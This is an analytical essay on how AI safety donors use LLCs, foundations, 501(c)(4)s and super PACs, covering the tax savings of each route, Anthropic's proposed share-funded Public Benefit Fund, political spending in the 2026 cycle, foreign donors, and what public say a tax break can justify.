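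An LLC can also work more closely with its owner's business than a foundation can. A foundation can't buy or rent anything from a company its donor controls, even at a bargain price. Brakman Reiser gives the example of Google, which wanted to use its own engineers and technology in its philanthropy. Leasing these to its private foundation for a dollar would have counted as self-dealing. An AI company would have the same problem if it sold discounted computing time to its controlling owner's foundation, though it could provide the time for free.

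The other attractions are privacy and control. An LLC doesn't file a public tax return, so outsiders can't see its grants or what it pays its executives. Its owner can also legally take the money back, whereas money in a private foundation has to stay in charity for good. Brakman Reiser says owners of philanthropic LLCs have given no sign of planning to take their money back.

She infers these advantages from the law, so they explain why an LLC is attractive but don't prove why Chan and Zuckerberg chose one. Zuckerberg said he wanted flexibility. Reich suspects that LLC donors also wanted to avoid disclosure. CZI has published more about its work over time, including what it spends on advocacy through a related 501(c)(4), which counts somewhat against his suspicion, at least for CZI. But CZI publishes this voluntarily and could stop at any time.

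### The bargain of 1969

The duties that LLCs escape mostly date from the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Politicians and commentators had objected to permanent foundations since the start of the twentieth century. According to Brakman Reiser and Dean, Congress settled the dispute with a kind of bargain. Foundations could still last forever, choose their own causes and enjoy fairly generous tax treatment. In return, they had to pay out money every year, publish detailed accounts, and keep out of politics and their donors' businesses.

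The authors argue that LLCs are eroding this bargain because rich donors can now keep the influence that foundations offer while avoiding the duties. The tax break they give up is too small to deter them, partly because many of the wealthiest Americans arrange their affairs to have little taxable income and so can't use large deductions. Emerson Collective, which Laurene Powell Jobs founded, and the Omidyar Network have used LLCs for around two decades, and even donors with giant foundations, such as Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, have LLCs.

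If tax breaks are part of a bargain that gives the public a say over donors' money, LLC donors get one of its benefits, because they can deduct their grants to charities. This weakens the objection that they haven't broken the bargain because they never accepted it. The objection would be stronger if they got none of the benefits, since it would then be odd to hold them to the bargain.

The reply still seems mostly right. Anyone can deduct a gift to a charity without taking on a foundation's duties. Foundation donors can also deduct money now, keep control of it, and let it grow almost tax-free until they decide where it should go. An LLC donor gets neither the early deduction nor the nearly tax-free growth. Donor-advised funds are a better example of erosion, since they offer both and have no payout requirement. Someone whose LLC gives to a donor-advised fund gets nearly all the benefits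 of the 1969 bargain without its main duties.

Brakman Reiser and Dean suggest two remedies. LLC donors could promise to be transparent and give an outside watchdog the power to enforce the promise. If disclosure deteriorated, the watchdog could have the LLC permanently taxed as a corporation, which would normally be expensive for its owner. Congress could also experiment with looser rules on foundations' investments and business dealings, so that fewer donors would have a reason to choose an LLC instead. A commenter on their essay opposed loosening the rules, arguing that a lot of self-dealing already goes on.

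The concern about self-dealing is fair, but stricter rules for foundations could also lead donors to use LLCs instead. If Congress raised the payout requirement to 10%, as the Institute for Policy Studies has considered, a donor who disliked the change could put future gifts in an LLC, which has no payout requirement and doesn't have to publish its accounts. The donor couldn't move money already in a foundation, so the rule would still apply to existing endowments. Anthropic's founders haven't yet given away most of their shares, so they could still choose an LLC.

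### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The largest philanthropic LLC connected with AI may belong to a company, Anthropic. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* announced a plan to commit 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned LLC, if stockholders approve. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

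At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's public offering, 5% of the company is worth about $75 billion. Olson calculates that the same stake would be worth $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion (*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026). Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges together would commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

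The fund may spend little on AI safety. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company, because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The company's main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

Anthropic has also promised that none of its equity in the fund will go toward lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This gives up one of the main freedoms of an LLC, but breaking the promise wouldn't trigger the penalty taxes that back up the rule for foundations. The promise also doesn't stop Anthropic from lobbying with its other money.

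#### Approval and control

On October 26, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that stockholders still had to approve the 5% proposal and that the company had not settled who would run the fund or receive its money. Anthropic listed its shares in November. Readers can check its final prospectus for a vote before the listing and its Form 8-K filings for a later one, since a listed company must report the result of a stockholder vote within four business days. If neither shows approval, it is safer to treat the $75 billion as a plan.

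Anthropic owns the fund, whoever runs it day to day, so it matters who controls the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, the co-founders' joint company has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that the trust picks four of the seven directors and that the trustees appoint their own successors.

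Unless Anthropic gives outsiders a role, final authority over the fund rests with a board whose majority answers to the trust. If the vote on the fund took place after the listing and counted as a general matter, the founders could approve the fund by themselves, leaving ordinary shareholders with little say and taxpayers with none.

#### How a company's LLC differs from a founder's

When a founder's LLC gives away shares, the founder bears the cost, but when Anthropic's fund does, all of the company's shareholders bear it, because each then owns slightly less of Anthropic. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic, so it would bear about $11 billion of a $75 billion gift. It would bear most or all of that without a vote, since Zinner reports that it holds a class of shares that can't vote on general matters. The charity expense that Weinberg reported cost shareholders in the same way.

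The tax rules also differ:

| | Founder's LLC | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim the deduction | The founder | Anthropic |
| Most that a deductible dollar saves in income tax | 35 cents | 21 cents |
| Floor on deductions each year | 0.5% of income | 1% of taxable income |
| Ceiling each year | 30% of income, for listed shares given to public charities | 10% of taxable income |
| Estate tax | 40% of what is left at death, unless it goes to charity or a spouse | None |
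| Regular public reports | None | Company accounts, without a required list of grants |

Anthropic gets no deduction for moving shares into the fund. It can claim one when the fund gives to a charity, but only for the part of the company's giving between 1% and 10% of its taxable income. Direct payments to workers would not normally count as charitable gifts.

Suppose Anthropic has $20 billion of taxable income in some future year and the fund gives charities $5 billion of shares. The floor is $200 million and the ceiling is $2 billion, so the company can deduct $1.8 billion. At the 21% corporate rate, it saves $378 million, or less than 8 cents for each dollar given. It can carry unused deductions forward for five years, but they will expire if it keeps giving at this rate. The company would need taxable income of roughly $140 billion a year to deduct a single gift of $75 billion in the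 time allowed. It could deduct nothing in a year without taxable income.

Anthropic also saves no capital gains tax by giving away its own shares, because a company owes no tax when it issues them. The fund's subsidy is therefore at most 21 cents per dollar, compared with the 73 cents that the critics calculated for an individual donor. On the day Anthropic announced the fund, Elon Musk said he would give every American child a share of SpaceX. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the tax scholar Ray Madoff estimated that this would cost about $10 billion and could save Musk about $7 billion in tax if he used a charitable vehicle. Her estimate works out to about 70 cents per dollar, close to the critics' figure, and presumably depends on similar assumptions.

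A company-owned LLC is worse for the public than a founder's LLC in one way. Estate tax eventually pressures a founder to give the money away or leave it to charity. A company never owes estate tax, so Anthropic's fund could hold its shares for as long as the company exists.

#### Dean's criticism and Anthropic's reason

Steven Dean, Brakman Reiser's co-author, told Marketplace that people should read the fine print. He said that foundations have to pay out only 5% of their assets a year, and that this fund would not have to do anything. Anthropic could even take all the money back.

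This describes LLC law correctly, and it is an important difference from the OpenAI Foundation, which also has no payout requirement but must keep its wealth in charity. If Anthropic's board decided in a bad year that the company needed the shares more than the fund did, charity law wouldn't stop it from reclaiming them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh the public interest against stockholders' returns, but that duty doesn't require any particular gift.

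Anthropic says it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) so that it could switch between forms of giving. This is a reasonable explanation for some of its plans. A charity can help people who are poor or in distress, but it would have trouble paying every worker in an occupation that AI had disrupted, including those who had found good jobs elsewhere.

But Anthropic could commit to giving the money away and stay flexible about who receives it. It could put a minimum annual payout in the LLC's operating agreement, publish a list of grants, and give an independent body a veto over any return of shares to the company. It would still be free to choose between a malaria charity and payments to displaced workers. The governance terms are therefore a better test of Dean's criticism than the choice of an LLC.

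### Whether LLC donors have paid for their freedom

Giving through an LLC can both weaken the public's tax-based claim on a donor and remove the duties of disclosure and payout. Defenders of LLCs argue that this is fair because the donor turned down a tax break, so the public has not subsidized the gift and has no grounds for complaint.

This argument works well for money that stays in the LLC or goes to lobbying, since the owner gets no charitable deduction for either. It is much less convincing for grants to AI safety charities, because the owner can give up little or nothing in tax savings in return for more freedom. In the example with two $100 million gifts, the LLC's owner gave up early deductions worth about $8 million and otherwise got the same income tax savings. The founder with a $50 million income gave up nothing and saved $85 million more in income tax than with a foundation.

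Critics can answer that the real reason for holding big donors to account was always their power, not their tax breaks. Brakman Reiser and Dean are mainly worried about the power of the rich, as were the early opponents of the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations. On this view, Congress attached duties to tax exemption because that was a convenient way to regulate foundations. An LLC that lobbies for AI laws has the same influence whether or not its owner got a deduction.

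The rules of 1969 had both purposes, and it helps to take them one at a time. Brakman Reiser says the payout rule was meant to stop donors from storing wealth tax-free in foundations. An LLC's owner has had no deduction for the money still inside it and pays tax on its income, so there is little reason to demand a payout on those grounds. (If the LLC gives to a donor-advised fund, there is a good reason to demand one from the fund.)

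The restrictions on politics are mostly about power. Disclosure is partly about power too, because it shows who is trying to influence public life, but it also lets the public check that subsidized money goes to charity. When there is no deduction, only that check becomes unnecessary. A critic who wants an LLC to publish its unsubsidized spending on AI policy needs a reason that would apply equally to a billionaire who paid for the same work from a personal bank account.

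## Judging gifts that earn no deduction

Donors can't deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups, political campaigns or super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. But an American who gives shares to a 501(c)(4) can still save more than 20 cents in tax for each dollar given, and sometimes more than 50. Donors abroad may have had no American tax to save.

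### The taxes that a 501(c)(4) gift avoids

*Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016), a guide for donors by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that a donor owes no capital gains tax when giving away the shares. For tax purposes, the group takes on the donor's original cost, so the whole gain counts as the group's when it sells. Because the group is an exempt organization, normally nobody pays tax on that gain.

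The exemption from gift tax is the other large saving. Americans who give away more than a lifetime limit, now $15 million, normally owe 40% on the excess. For years it was unclear whether gifts to advocacy groups were taxed this way. Luckey and Lunder (2012), in *501(c)(4)s and the Gift Tax*, advised Congress that the law contained no exemption for such gifts, so the gifts appeared to be taxable. Congress added an exemption in December 2015, in a law that Adler & Colvin describe in *PATH Act Provides Certainty Regarding Gifts* (2016).

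The exemption covers only gifts made during the donor's lifetime. A bequest to a 501(c)(4) earns no estate tax deduction, and Arnold & Porter warns that the estate may also have to include the assets of a group the donor controlled. An elderly donor who wants to fund advocacy therefore has a good reason to give while alive and let someone else run the group.

Congress does tax these groups when they spend money on elections. The tax is 21% of the group's election spending or its net investment income for the year, whichever is less. Lobbying doesn't count, because the IRS's *Political Activities of Exempt Organizations* defines the taxable activity as trying to influence who gets elected or appointed to office.

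Suppose a group sells $100 million of donated shares that cost the donor nothing and spends $30 million on election ads in the same year. It owes $6.3 million in tax. If it instead sells the shares in December and buys the ads in January, it owes tax only on what its investments earn in the second year. Arnold & Porter recommend this timing. Sending the money through a super PAC wouldn't avoid the tax, which also covers spending "through another organization" (Internal Revenue Code's *§ 527*).

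### Barre Seid's $1.6 billion gift

The best-documented example comes from outside AI. Barre Seid, a Chicago manufacturer, gave his electronics company, Tripp Lite, to the Marble Freedom Trust, a nonprofit run by the conservative legal activist Leonard Leo. The trust then sold the company to Eaton Corporation for about $1.6 billion. In *How a Secretive US Billionaire Handed His Fortune*, Perez, Kroll and Elliott (2022) called the gift the largest known donation to a political advocacy group in American history.

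Seid got no deduction, but lawyers estimate that he avoided up to $400 million in state and federal income tax, according to the reporting reproduced by Election Law Blog. That is roughly the tax on $1.6 billion at the 20% federal rate and Illinois's 4.95% rate ($399 million), assuming the company had cost him nothing. Axios' *The ultimate billionaire tax dodge* (2022) says he also avoided gift tax. He would have owed about $635 million in gift tax if he had given the company to his relatives instead.

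Perez told Democracy Now! that the tax saving had become "a public subsidy". This is the tax-subsidy argument without a deduction, and it is stronger here than for most gifts of shares. Usually nobody knows whether the donor would have sold, but Eaton bought Tripp Lite in the same month that Seid gave it away. (Timing like this carries a risk for donors. If a sale is practically certain before the gift, courts can tax the donor on it anyway.)

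Axios treats the gift of Patagonia, the clothing company, as a similar case. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave it to the Holdfast Collective, which was meant to keep the company and fund itself from the profits. No buyer was waiting, so it is much harder to say that the government lost capital gains tax.

In February 2024, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse and nine colleagues introduced a bill to close this route (U.S. Senate's *S. 3743* (2024)), but it never became law. It would have taxed anyone giving appreciated property to a 501(c)(4) as if they had sold it. Under it, Seid would have owed about $320 million in federal tax. The bill would have ended the subsidy without giving the public any say over the group. That may be the more natural remedy for someone whose complaint really is about tax.

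### The same $100 million by three routes

Donors to super PACs already face the rule that Whitehouse wanted. The Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 84 Transfer of appreciated property to political organizations* taxes a person who gives shares to a political organization as if they had sold them that day.

Suppose three donors each own $100 million of shares that cost them nothing. One American gives the shares to a 501(c)(4), which sells them the year before it spends anything on elections. Another American sells the shares, pays the tax, and gives the rest to a super PAC. The third donor, a foreigner living abroad, gives shares in a foreign company to an American charity.

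The table uses a capital gains rate of 23.8%, including the surtax on investment income, and ignores state taxes and the $15 million exemption.

| | 501(c)(4) | Sale, then super PAC | Donor abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the recipient can spend | $100 million | $76.2 million | $100 million, less any tax at home |
| US tax forgone if the donor would have sold the shares and spent the money | $23.8 million | None | None |
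| If the donor would have kept the shares until death and left them to heirs | $40 million | $16.2 million | None |
| If the donor would have sold them and left the proceeds to heirs | $54.3 million | $30.5 million | None |

Not every entry in the super PAC column is zero, because money given to a super PAC avoids the estate tax that would be due if it went to heirs. Money spent on yacht fuel avoids that tax too, so the column shows no subsidy if a political donation is treated as something the donor buys. It does show one if the donation is compared with a large gift to a relative, which can be taxable. Under either comparison, the donor has already paid $23.8 million in tax.

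For comparison, a gift of the same shares to a charity would cost the government between $58.8 million and $75.3 million if the donor could deduct all of it. Giving to a 501(c)(4) instead therefore reduces the subsidy by 21 to 35 cents per dollar. That is a real sacrifice, but a much smaller one for the largest donors. The founder who gave away $1 billion on an income of $50 million saved only about 3 cents per dollar from the deduction, and would lose about $31 million in tax savings by giving the shares to a lobbying group instead.

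The zeros for the donor abroad may not hold if the donor would otherwise owe American estate tax. Foreigners living abroad generally owe no American tax when they sell shares, and the Internal Revenue Code's *Sec. 2501 Imposition of tax* exempts their gifts of intangible property, such as shares, from gift tax. But if they die owning shares in an American company directly, estate tax normally applies to holdings above $60,000. Giving those shares away could save up to 40 cents on the dollar, though a well-advised investor can often avoid the estate tax by holding the shares through a foreign company.

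### AI safety's political money in 2026

AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on congressional and other races in the 2026 election cycle, according to an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The total covers both parties and includes gifts from individual researchers as well as the Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that raised $11.7 million between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4).

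Curi doesn't break down the $48 million by tax treatment. If donors had given all of it through 501(c)(4)s, as shares that cost them nothing, the government would have forgone about $11.4 million in capital gains tax. The true figure is probably far lower, since some donors gave directly to campaigns and super PACs, and others may have given cash.

#### Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and has ties to three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. By June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July.

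Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred the group from using the first gift to influence federal elections, though many journalists had assumed it would pay for election ads. (Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gets most of its donations from Coefficient Giving.) When Anthropic (2026) announced the July gift, it said neither donation could be used to help or hurt candidates at any level of government.

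Anthropic gets no charitable deduction for the $40 million. A company can sometimes deduct a payment to an advocacy group as a business expense, except for the part that pays for lobbying or campaigning. If Anthropic could deduct every dollar and had enough taxable profit, it would save $8.4 million at the 21% corporate rate. Anthropic doesn't mention tax in its July announcement, so the tax forgone could be anywhere from nothing to $8.4 million.

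Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from other donors, whose names it didn't disclose. Six others gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000.

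Cohen's gift saved him no capital gains tax, whether he gave cash or shares. An anonymous donor could have given shares to Public First Action, which could have sold them tax-free and sent the proceeds to the same super PAC. On a $5.5 million gift, the donor would have saved at most about $1.3 million. There is no evidence that any donor did this, but readers can check the group's Form 990 for signs of it. A group that receives more than $25,000 in noncash gifts must report the total value of donated shares on Schedule M of that form.

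A 501(c)(4) can't make election work its primary activity, and Transformer notes that most people take this to mean election work must be less than half of its spending. On that reading, a donor who wanted to pay for $10 million of election ads through such a group would need it to spend more than $10 million on something else.

#### The Coefficient Giving Action Fund

The Action Fund is Coefficient Giving's 501(c)(4), so Tuna and Moskovitz can't deduct what they give it. The government forgoes no income or capital gains tax if they give cash, but it may forgo nearly 24 cents per dollar if they give shares that have risen in value. Schedule M of the fund's tax return should show which they gave, at least for the fund as a whole.

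Its AI safety grants are harder to trace. *If you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search of Coefficient Giving's grant database for gifts to AI advocacy groups of this type. The search found only one notable grant, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The database may be incomplete, and a commenter listed several policy grants that the search had missed, though those apparently went to charities.

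A grant to a 501(c)(4) may have come from a private foundation rather than the Action Fund. Foundations can make such grants if they supervise how the group spends the money and don't earmark it for lobbying. If Good Ventures paid the $3 million, its donors were entitled to a deduction, even though they couldn't have deducted a direct gift to the same group.

#### Gifts to candidates

Employees of AI companies have also given directly to campaigns. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The median gift was $3,500, the most one person can give a federal candidate per election.

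These gifts earn no tax relief, though people often get this wrong. In May, Transformer corrected an article that had described a forum post as being about avoiding tax by giving to campaigns, when the post was about giving shares to organizations such as 501(c)(4)s. In *Don't Sell Stock to Donate*, jefftk warns that gifts of shares to campaigns don't get the same treatment.

### What donors say about giving up the deduction

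Some people who advise AI safety donors think the deduction leads donors to make worse choices. The forum post on advocacy points out that 11 big technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent $310,000. Research charities, meanwhile, were receiving grants of tens of millions of dollars. The post recommends that donors give to a 501(c)(4) instead, reducing the gift so that it costs them the same after tax as the charitable gift they had planned.

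Its example is a donor with an income of $5 million who plans to give a charity $1 million in cash. The first $25,000 is not deductible, because of the new floor. Deducting the rest saves the donor 35% of it, or $341,250, so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. The donor could give that amount to a 501(c)(4) instead and be no worse off. Donors whose gifts don't exceed the floor lose no deduction by choosing a 501(c)(4). For example, an engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction either way.

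The post leaves out gifts of shares, which matter most for people with equity in AI companies. If the donor's $1 million were in listed shares that had cost the donor nothing, selling them would leave $762,000 after tax. Giving them to a charity saves $341,250 through the deduction, so the gift costs only $420,750. The table shows how much each kind of recipient could get at the same cost to the donor, assuming the donor would otherwise have sold the shares.

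| Recipient | If the donor gives cash | If the donor gives zero-cost shares |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 501(c)(4) | $658,750 | About $552,000 |
| Super PAC | $658,750 | About $421,000 |

A donor with shares would therefore need to think a dollar does about 1.8 times as much good at a 501(c)(4) as at a charity, or 2.4 times as much at a super PAC.

Some donors do believe this. Quirk argues in *When is a dollar not a dollar?* that groups prefer unrestricted money because a charity can't campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying. A version of the essay, *Dollars in political giving are less fungible*, values a 501(c)(4) dollar at 1.5 times a charitable one. Quirk assumes a tax cost of 25%, which leaves the 501(c)(4) slightly ahead. With the figures in the table, the donor of cash would roughly break even, and the donor of shares would do better giving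 to the charity.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors in this field, is much more enthusiastic about politics and has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. If he is right, the tax cost hardly matters. But all these multipliers are personal judgments, and the forum post says its author hadn't verified his.

Quirk's more practical warning is about donor-advised funds. Money in these accounts can't go to a campaign or a PAC, and donors can't take it back. An AI company employee who puts most of their shares into a fund for the deduction may regret it at election time. Timing makes this worse because political advisers, according to Quirk, value early money much more than money that arrives close to the vote.

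Big funders also face obstacles. The forum post says that private foundations tend to avoid 501(c)(4)s because of the supervision rules, that most donor-advised funds and company matching programs won't support them, and that Coefficient Giving worries about its reputation when advocacy becomes politically charged. If so, tax law is part of the reason AI safety has more money for research than for lobbying. A commenter doubted that tax law mattered much, because charities doing AI risk advocacy were also short of money, even though foundations could easily fund them.

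### Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the cross-border question

Two of the best-known AI safety donors come from outside the United States. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian, co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, to the Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on the risks of AI. The tokens were worth more than $600 million on paper, but there were too few buyers for anyone to sell them all at that price.

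It isn't clear where either man was resident for tax purposes when he made his gifts, or whether he claimed any relief. Their nationalities don't show where they were resident, because most countries tax people according to where they live. The tax-subsidy argument may therefore apply to both men, one or neither.

If Buterin owed no American tax, the United States lost no revenue from his gift. His home country might have lost or gained revenue. The creators of Shiba Inu had sent him the tokens without being asked, so almost all of their value was gain. Some countries don't tax such gains. Canada generally treats a gift of property as a sale at market price, so a Canadian resident who gave tokens to a foreign charity could owe tax because of the gift.

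For Tallinn, the answer may vary from grant to grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants, so a reader still has to find out which person or organization paid. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If he still directly owns shares from that round, American estate tax could apply to them when he dies, and giving them away now could avoid it. American taxpayers would then have some claim to have subsidized the gift, depending on whether he would otherwise have kept the shares.

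#### Which public could be owed a say

American taxpayers might also have a claim because the charity itself is exempt from tax. If a foreign donor gives an American charity $500 million and the charity earns 5% a year on it, an ordinary company with the same earnings would owe about $5.3 million a year in tax. But the US Treasury would have collected nothing if the donor had kept the money abroad. Official lists of tax expenditures also don't count the exemption as a subsidy.

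Politicians make the claim anyway. In *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability* (2026), the House Ways and Means Committee says the benefits of tax exemption come "courtesy of the U.S. taxpayer". In July 2026 the committee approved two bills about foreign donors, mostly or entirely with votes from its Republican majority. Its main example was Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who it says has given more than $280 million to American tax-exempt groups.

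One of the bills would make exempt organizations report the total they receive from foreign nationals. According to PwC, it would cover those with at least $200,000 in annual receipts or $500,000 in assets. The other bill would penalize a large exempt organization that accepted a foreign gift and then, within two years, gave money to a political committee or a 501(c)(4). If that became law, an American charity that accepted a grant from a foreign AI safety donor might have to stop funding lobbying groups, even with money from its American donors.

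Tax doesn't explain the bills very well, although the committee's language is about taxpayers. The bills single out foreign donors, whose gifts usually cost the Treasury less than those of American donors who take a deduction. The worry is that foreigners are influencing American politics, which is a legitimate subject for legislation whether or not the groups pay tax.

If another country gave the donor tax relief, its taxpayers have the better claim to have helped pay for the gift. But their government can do little with that claim except set conditions on the relief, such as limiting it to charities that publish their accounts. Estonia, for example, couldn't make a Californian charity consult Estonian voters. If the donor lives somewhere that doesn't tax capital gains and offers no relief for the gift, perhaps no country's taxpayers helped pay for it.

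### Why the tax argument fades as gifts become more political

Tax relief shrinks as the purpose of a gift moves from charity toward elections. A donor to an AI safety charity may save up to 75 cents per dollar given, and a donor of shares to a lobbying group up to 54 cents. A donor who sells shares to fund a super PAC has to pay capital gains tax first. Congress largely intended this, since it chose not to subsidize lobbying the way it subsidizes charity.

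So the tax-subsidy argument is weakest against the donations that many people find most troubling. When Cohen gave $500,000 to influence elections, other taxpayers didn't fund a deduction or forgo capital gains tax revenue. An objection on taxpayers' behalf would be stronger against a donor who gave the same amount to a laboratory studying deceptive AI models.

Yet the public has more legal power over Cohen's gift. Super PACs have to disclose their donors. Candidates can accept only a few thousand dollars from each person, and foreign nationals and federal contractors can't contribute at all. Lawmakers justify these rules as preventing corruption and letting voters see who is trying to persuade them. Neither reason depends on a tax break, and Transformer's case against Public First Action's secrecy doesn't mention tax either.

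Gifts that pass through a 501(c)(4) on their way to a super PAC should worry both kinds of critic, because the donor can stay anonymous and may also avoid capital gains tax. Whitehouse's bill would have taxed the donated shares but kept the donor's name secret. Voters would probably find a disclosure law more useful, since it could reveal the name even if it left the tax saving in place.

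## Deciding what kind of say a tax break can justify

Even if a critic shows that a donor's gift cost the Treasury money, and that the money was in some sense public, the critic must still show in step 3 of the tax-subsidy argument that the subsidy justifies a public say over the gift. A tax break is a good reason for the public to check where the money went and whether it served a charitable purpose, but not to choose the grants. If the public wants to direct its share of a gift, it can collect the tax and spend it.

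### Six forms of say

The table lists the forms of say from weakest to strongest. The last column shows whether it matters if the donor saved 3 cents in tax per dollar given, like the founder with $1 billion of shares and a $50 million income, or 73 cents, the critics' maximum.

| Form of say | What the public could do | Does a partial subsidy support it? | Does the rate matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
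| Disclosure | See who received the money and how much | Yes | Hardly; the total in dollars matters more |
| Charitable-purpose test | Withdraw tax relief from gifts that serve no charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Payout rules | Make a foundation spend part of its assets each year | Yes, if the tax relief comes before the spending | Yes |
| Limits on lifespan | Close a foundation after, say, 100 years | Only in part | A little |
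| Cutting the tax break | Reduce or repeal relief for future gifts | Congress can do this without a subsidy argument | No |
| Public choice of causes | Pick or veto grants | No | It would limit the claim to the subsidized share |

The 3% rate is a poor guide to whether a tax break justifies even disclosure, because it doesn't show how much money taxpayers have at stake. The founder's gift cost the government $31 million, while a $1,000 gift that saved its donor the full 73 cents on the dollar would cost it $730. Nobody can identify which 3% of a grant taxpayers paid for, so a useful report has to cover the whole grant. This reasoning is weaker for donors' names. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from making all charities give the state the names of their major donors.

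Congress offers tax relief for charitable gifts, so almost by definition somebody has to apply a charitable-purpose test. A sham charity deserves no relief at either rate. But the test is broad. A nonprofit that studies deceptive AI models can pass it by doing research for the public's benefit, without showing that the research was the best use of the money.

The rate of tax saving does matter for payout rules. If the founder puts the $1 billion in a private foundation, the income tax saving is about $20 million. At a 5% payout, the foundation distributes $50 million a year, so its grants match the public's loss in about five months. A donor who saved 73 cents on the dollar would cost the public $730 million. The same foundation would take almost 15 years to match that, or a little over seven at a 10% payout. These figures assume that the endowment neither grows nor shrinks. The complaint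 that taxpayers paid up front and are still waiting is therefore much stronger against the second donor.

The foundation's own tax exemption saves it tax every year, whatever the donor saved at the start. Collins and colleagues cite average foundation returns of 7.2% a year over five years. On $1 billion that is $72 million, and an individual who realized all of it as capital gains would owe about $16 million more tax than the foundation does. This supports a permanent payout rule, though the existing rule already requires charitable spending of about three times that $16 million. Compliance can be uneven from year to year. The Lilly Endowment paid out 3% of its assets in 2024 and reached 5% in 2025 for the first time since 2009. The case for a payout rule is easier to make for donor-advised funds, which have none. In 2025, four of the largest sponsors held an average of $6.84 for every dollar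 they granted.

The case for limiting a foundation's lifespan has less to do with tax than it seems. Reich's essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review takes its 100-year limit from a proposal that John D. Rockefeller's advisers made to Congress in 1911, six years before the charitable deduction existed. Reich also quotes John Stuart Mill, who attacked perpetual endowments in 1833. Mill and the advisers objected to letting dead donors govern the living. The tax break supports a narrower rule, under which Congress would stop exempting an old foundation's investment income but let the foundation continue. Neither rule would constrain most AI safety donors much. Good Ventures could operate into the next century under a 100-year limit, and its founders say they are already spending almost fast enough to use up all their money.

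Congress can cut a tax break without showing that forgone tax is public money. It lowered the value of the deduction in 2025, and further changes may follow. Cohn (2026), in *Foundation assets keep growing amid tax threats*, reports that foundations' assets have reached nearly $2 trillion and that the administration is considering new taxes on them. Cutting the break gives the public its money back and removes the basis for any say that depended on the subsidy.

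#### Choosing the causes

A critic might propose a proportional rule, under which taxpayers direct the share of a gift they paid for. The founder would then direct $969 million of the billion and the public would direct $31 million. If taxpayers had instead paid 73 cents of each dollar, the public would direct $730 million.

But the government could direct that money more simply by taxing it. Elected representatives would then decide how to spend it as part of the regular budget. Leaving it with a charity and asking voters to pick the grants would require a second budget process for money that Congress had chosen not to collect. The 73 cents also includes tax that the donor might never have owed.

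Besides weakening the public's claim, a small subsidy gives the public less bargaining power, because donors can refuse the deal. Our founder could keep control of the whole $1 billion by giving up a deduction worth $31 million, for instance by paying for the same work through an LLC. A donor who stood to lose 35 cents of income tax relief per dollar would have more reason to accept public control.

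Some proposals would reduce donors' control without handing it to voters. In a 2022 interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings suggests limiting the deduction to gifts without restrictions on their use. A donor could still deduct a general gift to an AI safety lab, but not one that paid only for an experiment the donor chose. Private foundations would need a further provision, because a founder can make an unrestricted gift to a foundation and then run it. In Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations*, LaMarche suggests that foundations might have to include community representatives in their governance, and would also consider limiting their size. The tax break gives Congress a convenient way to impose such rules, but the reason for them is that donors have too much control, which would be just as true if donors had saved no tax.

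### Whether voters have already had their say

Voters elect Congress, which wrote the deduction and can repeal it at any time. *Defending Philanthropy Against Democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Americans have therefore democratically ratified private philanthropy. Someone may think the decision was bad, but that is a complaint about the result, not the procedure. The post adds that critics who do blame the procedure have to explain why Congress should control the money if it is too flawed to set the rules for charity.

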